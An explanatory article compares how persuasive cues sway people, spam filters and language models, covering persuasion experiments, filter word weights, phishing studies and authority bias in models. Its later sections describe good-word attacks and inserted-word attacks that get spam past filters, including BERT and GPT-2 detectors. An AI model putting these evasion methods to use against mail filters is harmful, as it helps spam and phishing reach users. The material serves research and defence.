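# Persuasive wording and who it sways: people, spam filters and language models compared

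## Surface cues and the three kinds of reader

Most persuasive messages give reasons for a claim and also use wording that makes the claim easier to accept. A toothpaste advertisement, for example, lists what the paste does and adds that dentists use it. For nearly a century, psychologists have studied how both the reasons and the wording affect people. Software now processes much of this text too. Spam filters sort incoming emails into wanted and unwanted, mostly by the words they contain. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, summarise documents, compare products and grade answers for people. The same phrase can therefore reach three kinds of reader, and it may not affect them equally or for the same reason.

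### One sentence in four versions

Suppose a shop sells a kettle and tries out four descriptions of it:

- Plain: "This kettle boils a litre of water in two minutes, so it will save you time."
- With an authority marker: "Experts recommend this kettle. It boils a litre of water in two minutes, so it will save you time."
- With a certainty word: "This kettle boils a litre of water in two minutes, so it will definitely save you time."
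- With social proof: "Chosen by 10,000 customers, this kettle boils a litre of water in two minutes, so it will save you time."

All four state the same fact about the kettle and draw the same conclusion from it. The added words are surface cues, which are words or phrases that can change a reader's response without changing the argument or the facts. An authority marker ties a claim to an expert, an institution, a title or a citation. A certainty word presents the claim as sure. Social proof is a statement that many other people believe, choose or do something. The kettle example could also include a hedge, which weakens the speaker's commitment ("I think it will save you time"), or a scarcity cue, which is a statement that supply or time is short ("only three left").

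Some cases are hard to classify under this definition. "Definitely" adds nothing about the kettle, but it does show how firmly the seller stands behind the promise. "Experts recommend" is both style and information, because it makes a claim that may be true or false, and if it is true, a sensible shopper has some reason to care. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) built a theory on this point in *Persuasion by a Single Route*. They observe that a reader who accepts an argument reasons from a general premise to a conclusion: whatever thins the ozone layer should be banned, freon thins it, so freon should be banned. A reader who accepts an expert's word reasons in the same form: what experts say is valid, Dr Smith is an expert, so Dr Smith is right about freon. The argument and the expert's word are both evidence to anyone who holds the relevant premise. A workable boundary is to count as argument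 the reasons a message gives about the thing itself, and as cue whatever concerns who vouches for it, how firmly, or how many agree.

The best-known catalogue of such shortcuts comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who sets out seven in Influence at Work's *The Science of Persuasion*:

- Reciprocity: people feel they owe something to whoever gave them something first.
- Scarcity: people want a thing more when there is less of it to be had.
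- Authority: people follow those who seem to know.
- Consistency: people try to act in line with what they said or did before.
- Liking: people agree more readily with those they like.
- Social proof: people take their lead from what others do.
- Unity: people favour those with whom they share an identity.

A short phrase can easily convey scarcity, authority or social proof, but reciprocity usually needs a gift, such as the mint that comes with a restaurant bill. A brief mention of expertise may be enough to sway people. In one of Cialdini's cases, receptionists at an estate agency began to mention a colleague's years of experience before putting a call through, and appointments rose by 20% and signed contracts by 15%. Cialdini gives no sample size or comparison group, so this is more an illustration than a measurement.

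Language models write this way too. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) looked for Cialdini's principles in 28 answers models gave to people considering another religion. Appeals to commitment and consistency appeared in 23 of the answers, authority in 17, social proof in 9 and scarcity in none.

### How a person arrives at a response

In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, the social psychologists Petty and Cacioppo (1986) argue that people want correct opinions but cannot examine every message closely, and that the effort they can or will spend on a given message varies enormously. Faced with a tax reform, one citizen consults lawyers and reworks the household's taxes, while another backs the plan because the Treasury Secretary seems credible. Petty and Cacioppo use "elaboration" to mean how carefully a person thinks about the information relevant to an issue.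 When elaboration is high, persuasion takes the central route, through the merits of the arguments, and when it is low, persuasion takes the peripheral route, through a simple cue such as the Secretary's apparent credibility.

The two routes are the ends of a continuum. A person's place on it depends on motivation (whether the message affects them) and ability (whether they know the subject and are free of distractions such as a radio). The theory predicts that cues gain influence as scrutiny falls, and that opinions formed by the central route last longer, predict behaviour better and are more resistant to counterarguments. Under the theory, the same feature of a message, such as "experts recommend", can serve as an argument, serve as a cue, or change how hard the reader thinks.

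Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, made a similar distinction between systematic readers, who work through the arguments, and heuristic readers, who apply rules learned from experience. One such rule is that experts are usually right, and another is that a message most listeners reject is probably wrong. In her first experiment, students who expected to discuss the topic later were swayed more by six arguments than by two, and liking the speaker made no difference. Students who did not expect a discussion were influenced by whether they liked the speaker, and the number of arguments had no effect on them.

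The trouble with that design is that six arguments look more impressive than two even to someone who has read none of them, so the number of arguments may itself work as a cue. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, fixed the number at eight and varied how good the arguments were. They told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the university was reviewing its policies, and played each of them a recording in favour of a compulsory examination for final-year students. Three things varied independently:

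- Relevance: the examination would start next year, or in ten years, long after these students had left.
- Source: the text came from a class at a local high school, or from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education under a Princeton professor.
- Arguments: the strong set offered statistics, for example that such examinations had reversed falling test scores elsewhere. The weak set offered opinion and anecdote, such as a friend of the author who took the examination and now had a prestigious post.

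The same man read every version. The students then rated the proposal, and the researchers converted the ratings to standard scores, in which one unit is one standard deviation.

| Examination starts | Arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

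Averaged over the strong and weak arguments, attributing them to the Carnegie Commission instead of a high-school class raised agreement by about 0.7 units when the examination was ten years away, and by about 0.1 when it would affect the students themselves. Argument quality had a larger effect when the examination was near, with strong arguments raising agreement by about 1.1 units more than weak ones, compared with roughly 0.3 for the distant examination.

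Parts of this classic result are weaker than its reputation suggests. The interaction between source and relevance was barely statistically significant by the usual threshold. Eighteen other students, who heard no recording, scored −0.18, and of the eight groups that did hear one, only the two given strong arguments about next year's examination differed reliably from them. Uninvolved students agreed more with the expert source than with the non-expert one, but the results do not show that the expert changed their original views. According to *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, when studies of this kind compare strong and weak arguments, they also mix an argument's strength, roughly how convincing it is, with its valence, roughly how attractive the thing it promises is.

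Kruglanski and Thompson raised a deeper objection. In the 1981 experiment, the information about the source was short and came first, while the arguments were long and came later, so uninvolved students may have used whatever was easy to take in. They reviewed thirteen leading experiments from both schools and found that the cue was easier to take in than the arguments in every one. In their own experiment they made the cue harder to take in. Students had to read a one-page résumé to learn whether the author of a letter about the same kind of examination was an expert on curricula or on physical education. Expertise now swayed only the involved students, who rated the proposal 0.22 with the expert and −0.95 with the non-expert on a scale from −4 to 4. When other students had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while reading, the expert's advantage disappeared.

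This is good evidence that length and effort drive at least part of the classic pattern. The dispute matters less for wording like that of the kettle sentences. "Experts recommend" is two words long and takes no effort, so under both theories it should work best on a reader who is barely paying attention.

### How a filter and a language model arrive at theirs

A simple spam filter has no equivalent of the two routes, because it does not distinguish arguments from cues. Each word has a word weight, the amount by which it moves the message's score towards "spam" or "legitimate", and the filter adds up the weights and compares the total with a cut-off. The weights come from messages that people have already sorted. If "experts" appeared more often in their spam than in their legitimate mail, the word counts against the kettle advertisement, even if it reassures a shopper. The filter treats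 "litre" in the same way.

A language model computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The model's predictions depend on its training, which has two broad stages.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across very large amounts of text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, so that it assigns a higher probability to the word that actually came next. Nobody teaches the model what an authority marker is, but if writers who begin a sentence with "experts agree that" mostly go on to treat the claim as true, a model that learns this pattern predicts their text better.

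Fine-tuning is later training, on chosen examples or ratings, that turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions. Developers show the model good answers to imitate. Many also collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a second model, called a preference model, whose scores guide the first model's training. If those people were swayed by confident wording, the scores can pass that tendency on to the first model. An inherited susceptibility is a model's tendency, learned from human text or ratings, to be swayed by a cue.

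Language models also serve as judges that score or compare answers, usually because human graders are slow and expensive. Researchers check these model judges by having people score a sample of the same answers, which is why *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* had human raters score its 28 answers. A surface cue that sways a model judge changes the grade, and if grades are used in training, the cue may also affect the next model.

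*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) provides some direct evidence of what an authority marker does inside a model. Kumar and Chopra recorded the internal activity of five families of open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download, with and without a note attributing an answer to a verified source. They then added the average difference to the models' activity on questions without the note. In four of the five families, at the most effective setting for each, between 16% and 59% of previously correct answers flipped to the wrong one. In these models, the cue therefore works at least partly through an internal signal that can change answers even when the words are missing.

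### Measuring the effect of a cue

As with the four kettles, the basic method is to write two texts that differ only in the cue, give each to comparable readers, and compare the responses. With a model, the experimenter can give both versions to the same reader. Kumar and Chopra asked each trivia question with no note, with a note saying that a verified source endorsed the right answer, and with the same note endorsing a wrong one. They measured the flip rate, the share of questions the model got right without a note but wrong with the misleading one. It was between 45% and 88% in seven of eight models. To check whether any extra sentence would distract a model, they also tried a factual note in the same format, which flipped at most 2.9% of answers.

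Researchers report such effects in several units. The simplest is the shift in choice rate. If 50 of 100 shoppers pick a kettle without an expert recommendation and 60 of 100 pick it with one, the shift is 10 percentage points. The odds ratio compares the odds, meaning the number who choose the kettle divided by the number who do not. Here the odds rise from 50:50 to 60:40, or from 1 to 1.5, so the odds ratio is 1.5. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. The same odds ratio can correspond to a much smaller shift in choice rate. If 90 of 100 shoppers would have bought the kettle anyway, an odds ratio of 1.5 raises the number only to about 93. For attitudes measured on a scale, researchers use standard scores, as in the 1981 experiment, or a correlation. *Argumentation Explicitness and Persuasive Effect* (1998), which pooled studies of messages with and without source citations, expressed every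 comparison as a correlation so that it could average them.

Texts that differ only in the cue are hard to write. Hosman, Huebner and Siltanen (2002), in *The Impact of Power-of-Speech Style, Argument Strength, and Need for Cognition*, compared a firm and a tentative version of a speech in favour of higher parking fees. The tentative version contained 15 or 16 hedges, hesitations and tag questions, so any effect can't be attributed to hedges alone. It also changed a finding that held "in virtually every case" to one that held "in some cases". This weakened the claim itself, so a reader who found it less convincing would be responding to the content.

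### Being moved and being wrongly moved

Whether a reader is wrong to respond to a cue depends on the cue's evidential value, which is how much more often it accompanies true claims or good products than false or bad ones. If sellers attach "experts recommend" to 60% of good kettles and 30% of bad ones, the phrase favours a good kettle by two to one, and an undecided shopper should lean towards buying. If they attach it to good and bad kettles equally often, it has no evidential value and any shift in response to it is an error. Chaiken noted that shortcuts cause errors in both directions, since a reader who relies on the source will accept some bad conclusions and reject some good ones.

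An experiment can separate the two only if the right answers are known and the advice is sometimes wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw an AI prediction, either alone or with an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language. People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it appeared alone, but accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because reliance on wrong predictions had grown at least as much as reliance on right ones.

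The experiment provides less evidence about persuasive wording itself, because the most heavily persuasive explanations did not raise reliance further, and they also contained exaggerated and manipulative language that readers may have noticed. But measuring reliance alone would have shown only that explanations work. The flip rate has the opposite limitation, since it counts only the answers that a misleading note makes wrong and omits those that a model following every verified source gains when the source is right.

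## How a spam filter turns a word into a score

Anyone can work out by hand how a simple spam filter scores a word, but not how a shopper or a language model will respond to it. The classic method, naive Bayes, counts how often each word appears in a set of spam and a set of legitimate messages, then uses the counts to judge new mail. Researchers first tried the method on spam in 1998, and within a few years many filters relied on it.

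### From word counts to a decision

The filter has to estimate the odds that a message is spam. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), give the standard calculation:

1. Start with the prior odds, P(spam) / P(legitimate), which depend only on how much of the incoming mail is spam. If 80 messages in 100 are spam, the prior odds are 80/20, or 4.
2. For each word in the message, take P(word|spam), the probability that a spam message contains it, and divide by P(word|legitimate), the probability that a legitimate message does. A word that appears in 10% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail has a ratio of 10.
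3. Multiply the prior odds by all of these ratios. The result is the odds that this message is spam.
4. Take the logarithm, which turns the multiplication into a sum.
5. Compare the sum with a threshold, and block the message if the sum is higher.

The sum in step 4 looks like this:

log odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + log [P(word 1|spam) / P(word 1|legitimate)] + log [P(word 2|spam) / P(word 2|legitimate)] + …

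Each term after the first is the weight of one word. The weight is positive if the word is more common in spam, negative if it is more common in legitimate mail, and zero if it is equally common in both.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, with a simplifying assumption. An exact calculation would require counting how often this exact combination of words occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, but no pile of mail is large enough for that. The method therefore assumes that, within each pile, every word occurs independently of the others. This "naive" assumption is false, since a message that contains "100%" is much more likely than most to contain "guaranteed", but the filter often sorts mail well anyway.

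A word's weight is similar to the evidential value of a cue, except that it helps separate spam from legitimate mail instead of bad kettles from good ones.

### "Act", "act" and "free"

In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham described a filter of this kind that he had trained on his own mail. He gave each word a spam probability, p, instead of a ratio. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, p is the chance that a message containing the word is spam, and the word's ratio is p / (1 − p).

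The figures for a worked example come from the next version of the filter, which Graham (2003), in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, trained on roughly 10,000 messages of each kind. He set the prior odds to 1, because the share of spam in his mail changed so much from hour to hour that it was useless as a predictor. The word "Act" had a spam probability of 0.98, "act" had 0.62, and "free" in the body of a message had 0.6546. Suppose that a message has only two words that count:

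| | "Act" and "free" | "act" and "free" |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio for "Act" or "act" | 0.98 / 0.02 = 49 | 0.62 / 0.38 = 1.63 |
| Ratio for "free" | 0.6546 / 0.3454 = 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Odds of spam | 92.9 | 3.09 |
| Probability of spam | 98.9% | 75.6% |
| The same as a sum of natural logarithms | 0 + 3.89 + 0.64 = 4.53 | 0 + 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13 |

Graham blocked mail with a spam probability above 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 2.20. At that threshold, the message with "Act" goes to the spam folder and the message with "act" reaches the inbox. He attributes the difference to spam containing more commands, which tend to begin with a capitalized verb. The capital therefore raises the score because spammers often put the word at the start of a sentence, whether or not "Act" persuades people more than "act" does.

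The prior can also change the verdict. If four in five incoming messages were spam and the filter accounted for that, the odds for "act" and "free" would rise from 3.09 to 12.4, a spam probability of 92.5%, and the filter would block that message as well.

Graham counted every occurrence of a word in legitimate mail twice, because losing a real message is much worse than seeing an advertisement. A spam probability of 0.62 for "act" therefore means that the word was a little over three times as common in his spam as in his legitimate mail. Without the double counting, it would mean 1.6 times as common. He also scored each message on only the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5, so that the neutral words in a long, chatty message couldn't outweigh its sales pitch.

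His first filter ignored capitals, punctuation and position, so it gave every form of "free" the same spam probability, 0.76. When he separated the forms, plain "free" had a probability of 0.65, "FREE" 0.87, "Free" and "free!" 0.92, "free" in the subject line 0.98, and "free!!" 0.9999, the highest value he allowed. "Free" scored higher than "FREE", though someone writing rules from intuition would probably have ranked them the other way round.

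### The same sum with different training

Logistic regression, which Lowd and Meek call a maximum entropy filter, also adds up word weights and compares the total with a threshold. Its formula is

odds of spam = exp(λ0 + λ1X1 + λ2X2 + …)

where X1 is 1 if the message contains the first word in the filter's vocabulary and 0 if it does not, λ1 is that word's weight, and λ0 is a constant that every message receives. The difference is in where the weights come from. Naive Bayes takes each one from the counts for a single word, and its training aims at a good description of the mail in both piles. Logistic regression adjusts all the weights together, and the only aim is to predict the labels, spam or legitimate, as well as possible from the words.

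This matters most for words that tend to appear together. Suppose "100%" and "guaranteed" always appear together, in 10% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail. Naive Bayes multiplies the odds of spam by 10 for each word, or 100 in total, although the second word adds no information. Logistic regression would find weights that multiply the odds by about 10 for the pair.

Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004. They set each filter's threshold so that it wrongly blocked 10% of the legitimate mail in a test set. They attributed this high rate partly to users' labelling mistakes. At that setting, logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

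The logistic filter also had more extreme weights than the naive Bayes filter. To compare the two, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that words adding up to −1 would be just enough to get half of all blocked spam through. The most negative weight was −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the logistic filter, where one entry therefore supplied almost two thirds of the total needed. A spammer who guessed the right words would gain more against the logistic filter, even though it was the more accurate of the two.

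### Sales wording as evidence against a message

The developers of SpamAssassin, a free filter for mail servers, wrote many of its rules by hand and published them, so its treatment of persuasive phrases is unusually easy to inspect. An early file of phrase rules covers most of the surface cues in the kettle example. One rule matches an appeal to authority, "seen on" followed by TV, CNN, Oprah or the *New York Times*. Others match claims of certainty ("100% guaranteed" and "absolutely legal"), social proof ("join millions" and "join thousands") and scarcity ("limited time offer", "supplies are limited" and "while supplies last"). The description of the "risk free" rule, "Risk free. Suuurreeee....", shows the developers' own opinion of this language.

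Each rule has a score. SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* explains that the program adds up the scores of all the rules that match a message and marks the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold. The default threshold, which the manual describes as "quite aggressive", is 5.0 and was still 5.0 in SpamAssassin 4.0.0.

The developers chose the phrases but did not choose most of the scores. A perceptron, a simple learning program that also looks for weights that separate two classes, fitted them to sorted mail. According to the scores file in a 2013 update of SpamAssassin, the aim was about one wrongly blocked message in every 2,500 legitimate ones. Each rule has up to four scores, for use with or without two other sources of evidence: network checks, such as lists of known spam servers, and a trained Bayesian filter. These are the scores with neither and with both:

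| Wording that triggers the rule | Phrase and local rules only | With network checks and Bayesian filter |
|---|---|---|
| "Act Now", with a capital A and N | 1.404 | 2.211 |
| "guaranteed!", with the exclamation mark | 2.202 | 2.704 |
| "100% guaranteed" | 2.699 | 2.699 |
| "As Seen" in the subject line | 2.711 | 1.461 |
| "join millions" or "join thousands" | 0.700 | 1.026 |

All the scores are positive, so each of these phrases counts against the message. The phrase "100% guaranteed!" triggers two rules. With all the tests switched on, their scores add up to 5.403, which is enough to mark a message as spam if no other rule lowers its total. With phrase and local rules only, they add up to 4.901, just short of the threshold. The developers evidently decided that this was too harsh, because a comment in a later SpamAssassin rules file limits the "guaranteed!" rule to 1.0 because of its potential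 for false positives (legitimate messages that the filter blocks).

The table also shows that a fitted score doesn't measure how pushy a phrase is, because the score depends on what the rest of the filter already covers. When the filter has other evidence to use, "As Seen" loses almost half its score, while the score for "guaranteed!" rises.

Graham's filter had no hand-written list of sales phrases, but it produced similar results from counts alone. In his 2002 figures, "guarantee" had a spam probability of 0.98, "offers" 0.96, "prices" 0.94 and "valuable" 0.82. "Sorry", at 0.08, and "quite", at 0.03, counted in a message's favour. He also lists "apparently", a hedge, among the words that are unusually rare in spam. In one borderline case, "promotion", "quality", "investment" and "valuable" raised the score, while "sorry", "supported" and "very" lowered it. With eight more words included,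 the score was 0.9027, barely over his threshold.

### Why a cue can attract a person and count against a message

"100% guaranteed" raises a spam filter's score because spammers tend to write it. Any effect it has on a shopper comes from what it seems to promise. The two can be connected, because senders choose their words for their effect on people. Graham argues that spammers write exciting pitches because these bring in more replies, and that they need every reply they can get. He puts the response to spam at no more than 15 per million messages, against 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue. If he is right, a phrase that persuades people will spread through spam, and the filter will then give it more weight as a sign of spam.

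This argument rests on the spammers' incentives, and Graham did not test one pitch against another. The link also does not hold for every cue. A phrase that shops and spammers use equally often has a weight of zero, however well it works on customers. If only spammers use a clumsy phrase, it has a large weight even if it has never sold anything. The word weight measures how well a phrase separates the two groups of senders, and persuasiveness is only one reason that one group might use a phrase more than the other.

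People, like the filter, can learn which phrases tend to appear in spam. Someone who has deleted hundreds of messages headed "100% guaranteed" may come to treat the phrase as a warning, which is reasonable given the mail they have received. A reader's response differs most from the filter's when the reader has seen little spam or is too interested in the offer to think about where it came from.

The filter can also block honest senders who use the same vocabulary as spammers. In one month Graham's improved filter caught all but 4 of about 1,750 spam messages, but it also blocked three legitimate ones. Two were newsletters from companies he had bought things from. The companies had just switched to commercial mailing services, and their newsletters had begun to look more like spam. The third, from someone in Egypt, was written entirely in capitals and, by the filter's measure, resembled a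 Nigerian scam.

One of the four spams the filter missed was a friendly note from a stranger who said they had finished a homepage and asked Graham to take a look, followed by a link to a pornographic site. He also had trouble filtering messages from senders posing as a woman inviting him to chat, which he called the one kind of sales pitch that needs no sales talk. Such messages try hard to persuade, but they use the words of ordinary correspondence, so a filter that scores single words finds few to count as signs of spam.

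### Getting spam through with ordinary words

A spammer who can't give up the pitch can outweigh it by adding words that are common in legitimate mail and rare in spam. Researchers call this a good word attack. Lowd and Meek calculated how many such words a spammer would need without any access to the filter, and the number depended heavily on how the spammer chose them.

Random dictionary words had positive weights on average, so spammers who added them tended to push their messages further towards "spam". Most email was already spam by then, and so many spammers had used random words that an unusual word had become a sign of spam.

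The most frequent words of everyday English helped spam get past the filter, but only weakly. A spammer would have needed between about 850 and 2,100 of them, depending on the source of the word list, to get half of the blocked spam through.

The best method imitated the way the filter itself scores words. Lowd and Meek compared public collections of ordinary text with an archive of recent spam, and ranked words by how much more common they were in the ordinary text. With a list drawn from Reuters news articles of 1987, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes. With a list from online discussion posts of 1992, 149 were enough against logistic regression. The Reuters list worked best against naive Bayes but worst against logistic regression, where a spammer would have needed 735 words. Lowd and Meek projected these figures from the typical weight of a word on each list, without sending padded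 messages, and the figures describe filters and mail of 2004.

A word can lower a message's spam score without making the offer more attractive. One spam message that reached Graham's inbox contained "guarantee" and "prices", both strong signs of spam, but also "perl", "python", "tcl", "scripting" and "morris". Each of those five words had a spam probability of 0.01, because Graham is a programmer and has a friend called Morris. Together they divided the odds of spam by about 9.5 billion, while "guarantee" multiplied them by only 41. In most other people's mail, the five words would have been neutral. Graham compares a word like "Lisp", a programming language, to a password for his inbox.

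Lowd and Meek point out that a spammer could hide a word list by pasting in a paragraph from the web that is rich in the right words. A person can skip that paragraph and go straight to the offer, but both of their filters add every word to the total.

Retraining the filter often was the remedy that worked in their tests. They padded spam with words from lists of especially effective ones, which cut the amount that the original filters blocked by between 63% and more than 99%. After they added padded examples to the training data, both filters again blocked about as much spam as before the attack. This test favoured retraining, because the new attacks drew on the same lists as the training examples. The principle is still sound, because once spammers overuse a word, the counts change and it stops helping them. *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam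 Filters* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) describes a different defence, which cuts each email into segments and calls the whole message spam if any segment looks like spam, so that innocent padding elsewhere can't cancel out the pitch.

### Word changes and newer filters

Later filters use neural networks, which can account for word order and context, so no word has one fixed weight. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, tested six of these filters, one built on a small pretrained language model. When not under attack, the six correctly sorted between 97% and 99% of messages in a standard collection of emails. To find the words that mattered most, Hotoğlu and colleagues gave one of the networks each word by itself and recorded the spam probability it produced, a rough equivalent of a word weight.

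Deleting the highest-scoring words, or replacing them with a marker for an unknown word, sharply reduced accuracy in all six filters. Although the filters used context, they still depended on a fairly small set of telltale words. Swapping the same words for synonyms reduced accuracy much less, and so did swapping them for antonyms, which can reverse what a sentence claims. This doesn't show that meaning has no effect on the filters, because many of the chosen words had no synonym or antonym to swap in, so those attacks changed far less of the text.

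The newer filters also lacked some of the evidence that Graham had found useful. Before training, Hotoğlu and colleagues converted all text to lower case and removed numbers and punctuation, a common way to simplify the data. This turns "Act" into "act", "free!!" into "free", and "100% guaranteed!" into "guaranteed".

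## How people, filters and language models read deceptive email

Phishing is email that poses as a message from someone trustworthy to get the recipient to click a link, open a file or hand over a password. People, filters and language models all face it every day, and it has a known right answer, which is not to comply. But a filter only has to decide whether a message is unwanted, while a person has to get through an inbox of mostly real messages.

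### What people do when they don't know it is a test

In *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, Sommestad and Karlzén pooled 48 papers in which researchers sent imitation phishing emails to people at work or university. On average, 21% of recipients did what the email asked (95% confidence interval 19% to 24%). The rate was 24% for emails that asked for a click, 21% for those that asked for a password, and only 2% for those that told recipients to run a program.

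Success rates for individual scams vary enormously around these averages. In one study of students, 0.3% fell for a scam about a credit card and 37% for one about course registration. Across 39 comparisons within the same population, the better scam succeeded 5.9 times as often as the worse one. That ratio is somewhat inflated because Sommestad and Karlzén decided which scam was "better" after seeing the results, so no comparison could give a ratio below one. Even so, the story in an email clearly has a large effect on how many people fall for it.

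Researchers have paid less attention to wording than to recipients. Of the 140 statistical tests in the papers, 116 concerned the recipient, for example age or personality, and only 16 concerned the message. Emails that used an established persuasion tactic, such as an appeal to authority, succeeded 2.6 times as often as those that did not, but only two studies explicitly tested such tactics.

In one experiment in the meta-analysis, which compared several of Cialdini's principles, authority in the body of the email worked less well than the other techniques, contrary to the usual view of authority. Friendly, humorous wording drew responses from 10.3% of recipients, and wording that stressed scarcity and a need for swift action drew 9.1%. Sommestad and Karlzén suggest that either real phishers, who rely heavily on authority, are writing worse emails than they could, or the researchers did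 not invoke authority effectively.

*Lumen* (2021) describes what appears to be the same experiment, by Wright and colleagues, with more than 2,000 participants. It also cites Oliveira and colleagues, who found authority highly effective with both younger and older internet users. *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?* cites another study that found almost the reverse of Wright's ranking, with people highly susceptible to authority and less so to liking and social proof.

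Part of the trouble is that "authority" means different things in these studies. In the kettle example, "experts recommend" was added to an otherwise unchanged description. When a phishing email claims to come from the recipient's bank, its whole story depends on that authority, and removing it would leave a different scam. An experiment that compares an email from "the bank" with one from "a friend" therefore changes the story as well as the cue.

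The larger recent studies find little difference between cues. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, sent more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails to about 1,300 employees of 20 European companies over a year. They wrote 31 templates and recorded whether each one was urgent and whether it invoked authority. Weighting each template by the number of groups that received it, their published results give these averages:

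| Template | Share of recipients who acted unsafely |
|---|---|
| Urgent | 5.1% |
| Not urgent | 4.9% |
| Invokes authority | 5.1% |
| Does not invoke authority | 4.7% |

The individual templates' success rates ranged from 0% to 36%. The most successful was a routine, non-urgent notification from a work-tracking tool, although only two of the 30 groups received it. The comparison is rough because the templates differed in subject as well as in cues, and employees who failed a test had to take a short course, so recipients of later emails were warier.

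Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) worked with the retailer Walmart to test 26 cues of five types in deceptive emails sent to more than 50,000 employees. Overall, 7.22% clicked and 16.81% reported the email. Preliminary results from a follow-up survey of nearly 3,000 of the employees suggest that clicking did not differ between the types of cue.

### What people do when they know

The results look different when readers know that some or all of the emails are fraudulent. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 working adults in the United States read simulated spear-phishing emails, which are tailored to the recipient. A language model had written the emails, and the participants knew they were all fake. They rated how convincing each email was and chose what they would do with it. In 36.9% of cases, they said they would open the link.

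Participants then explained what they found convincing and unconvincing about the emails they had rated highest and lowest. Urgency came up 82 times, with 52.4% of those comments treating it as convincing and 47.6% as suspicious. One participant wrote that a warning about missing a 48-hour deadline "got me thinking", while another wrote, "Why must this be urgent? why the pressure?"

The even split on urgency is weaker evidence than it looks, because Francia and colleagues asked everyone for reasons on both sides. A cue that pushed readers in neither direction would also produce something close to 50:50. Under the same questions, though, comments on other features leaned one way. Offers of a benefit or reward were convincing in 75.8% of comments about them, while 93.5% of comments about the choice of channel, such as an email where the reader expected a phone call, were negative. Urgency gave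 some readers a reason to believe the email and others a reason to doubt it.

Comments about the sender and the sender's authority were 42.1% positive and 57.9% negative. The positive comments mentioned job titles and familiar departments, while many of the negative ones complained that the sender was unknown or that there was no way to check who the sender was. Those readers wanted better evidence of authority, so the negative majority does not mean that authority backfired.

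In other experiments, people sort genuine emails from fraudulent ones. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on phishing written by language models, reports that people recognise scarcity-based messages more easily and that adding authority significantly reduces their accuracy. *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (2024) describes a similar result from an experiment with authority, scarcity and social proof, in which people were worst at detecting the phishing emails that used authority.

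The same survey also describes an experiment that seems to disagree. Emails that combined authority with scarcity were the most likely to arouse suspicion, whether they were fraudulent or genuine. Readers can catch more phishing by getting better at telling it from real mail or by becoming readier to call any email phishing. A cue that makes them suspicious of genuine and fraudulent mail alike mainly has the second effect, so they will catch more phishing emails but also reject more real messages.

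Participants in that experiment also suspected it was about phishing, and they were more accurate on the phishing emails than on the genuine ones. Knowing or guessing the purpose of a test can make people more likely to suspect fraud.

### Language models that screen or act on email

Developers can fine-tune a language model to label messages as spam or legitimate, which makes it a more elaborate spam filter. They can also give a general-purpose model access to an inbox and ask it to answer, archive or report incoming messages.

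Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, tested the first kind. They fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2, two small models from 2018 and 2019, on two collections of email. The finished filters missed between 0.9% and 3.3% of ordinary spam. Tang and Li then added words that were known to mislead an older type of filter, one that ignores word order. The words misled the language models too, but how much depended on where they stood:

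| Position of the added words | Spam missed |
|---|---|
| No added words | 0.9–3.3% |
| Start of the email | 100% |
| After the first sentence | 33–45% |
| End of the email | 3–10% |

Tang and Li attribute the effect of position to the way language models use earlier text as context for later text. A simpler explanation is possible, because their models read only the first 32 tokens of each message, roughly a sentence or two. A block of unusual words at the start could fill most of that space, so that the model saw almost none of the spam. The model would usually not have seen words at the end of a long email. The experiment shows that these filters could be misled, but the 100% figure is weak evidence about a model that reads the whole message.

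Another of Tang and Li's tests gives better evidence that a fine-tuned model, despite its pretraining, can depend on the particular mail it learned from, much as word weights do. GPT-2 was 99.0% accurate when they trained and tested it on mail that came mainly from a mailing list for linguists. Its accuracy fell to 78.3% when they tested the same model on business email from the energy company Enron. After training on the linguists' mail, BERT flagged 82.6% of legitimate text messages as spam.

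Chen and colleagues compared five academic and five industrial phishing detectors. One of the industrial detectors missed some phishing emails that the best academic detector caught. Urgent language was 23 to 41 percentage points less common in these missed emails than in those both detectors caught, while general conversational style did not differ reliably between the two groups. This is only an association, but it fits the idea that overt pressure helps a detector recognise fraud.

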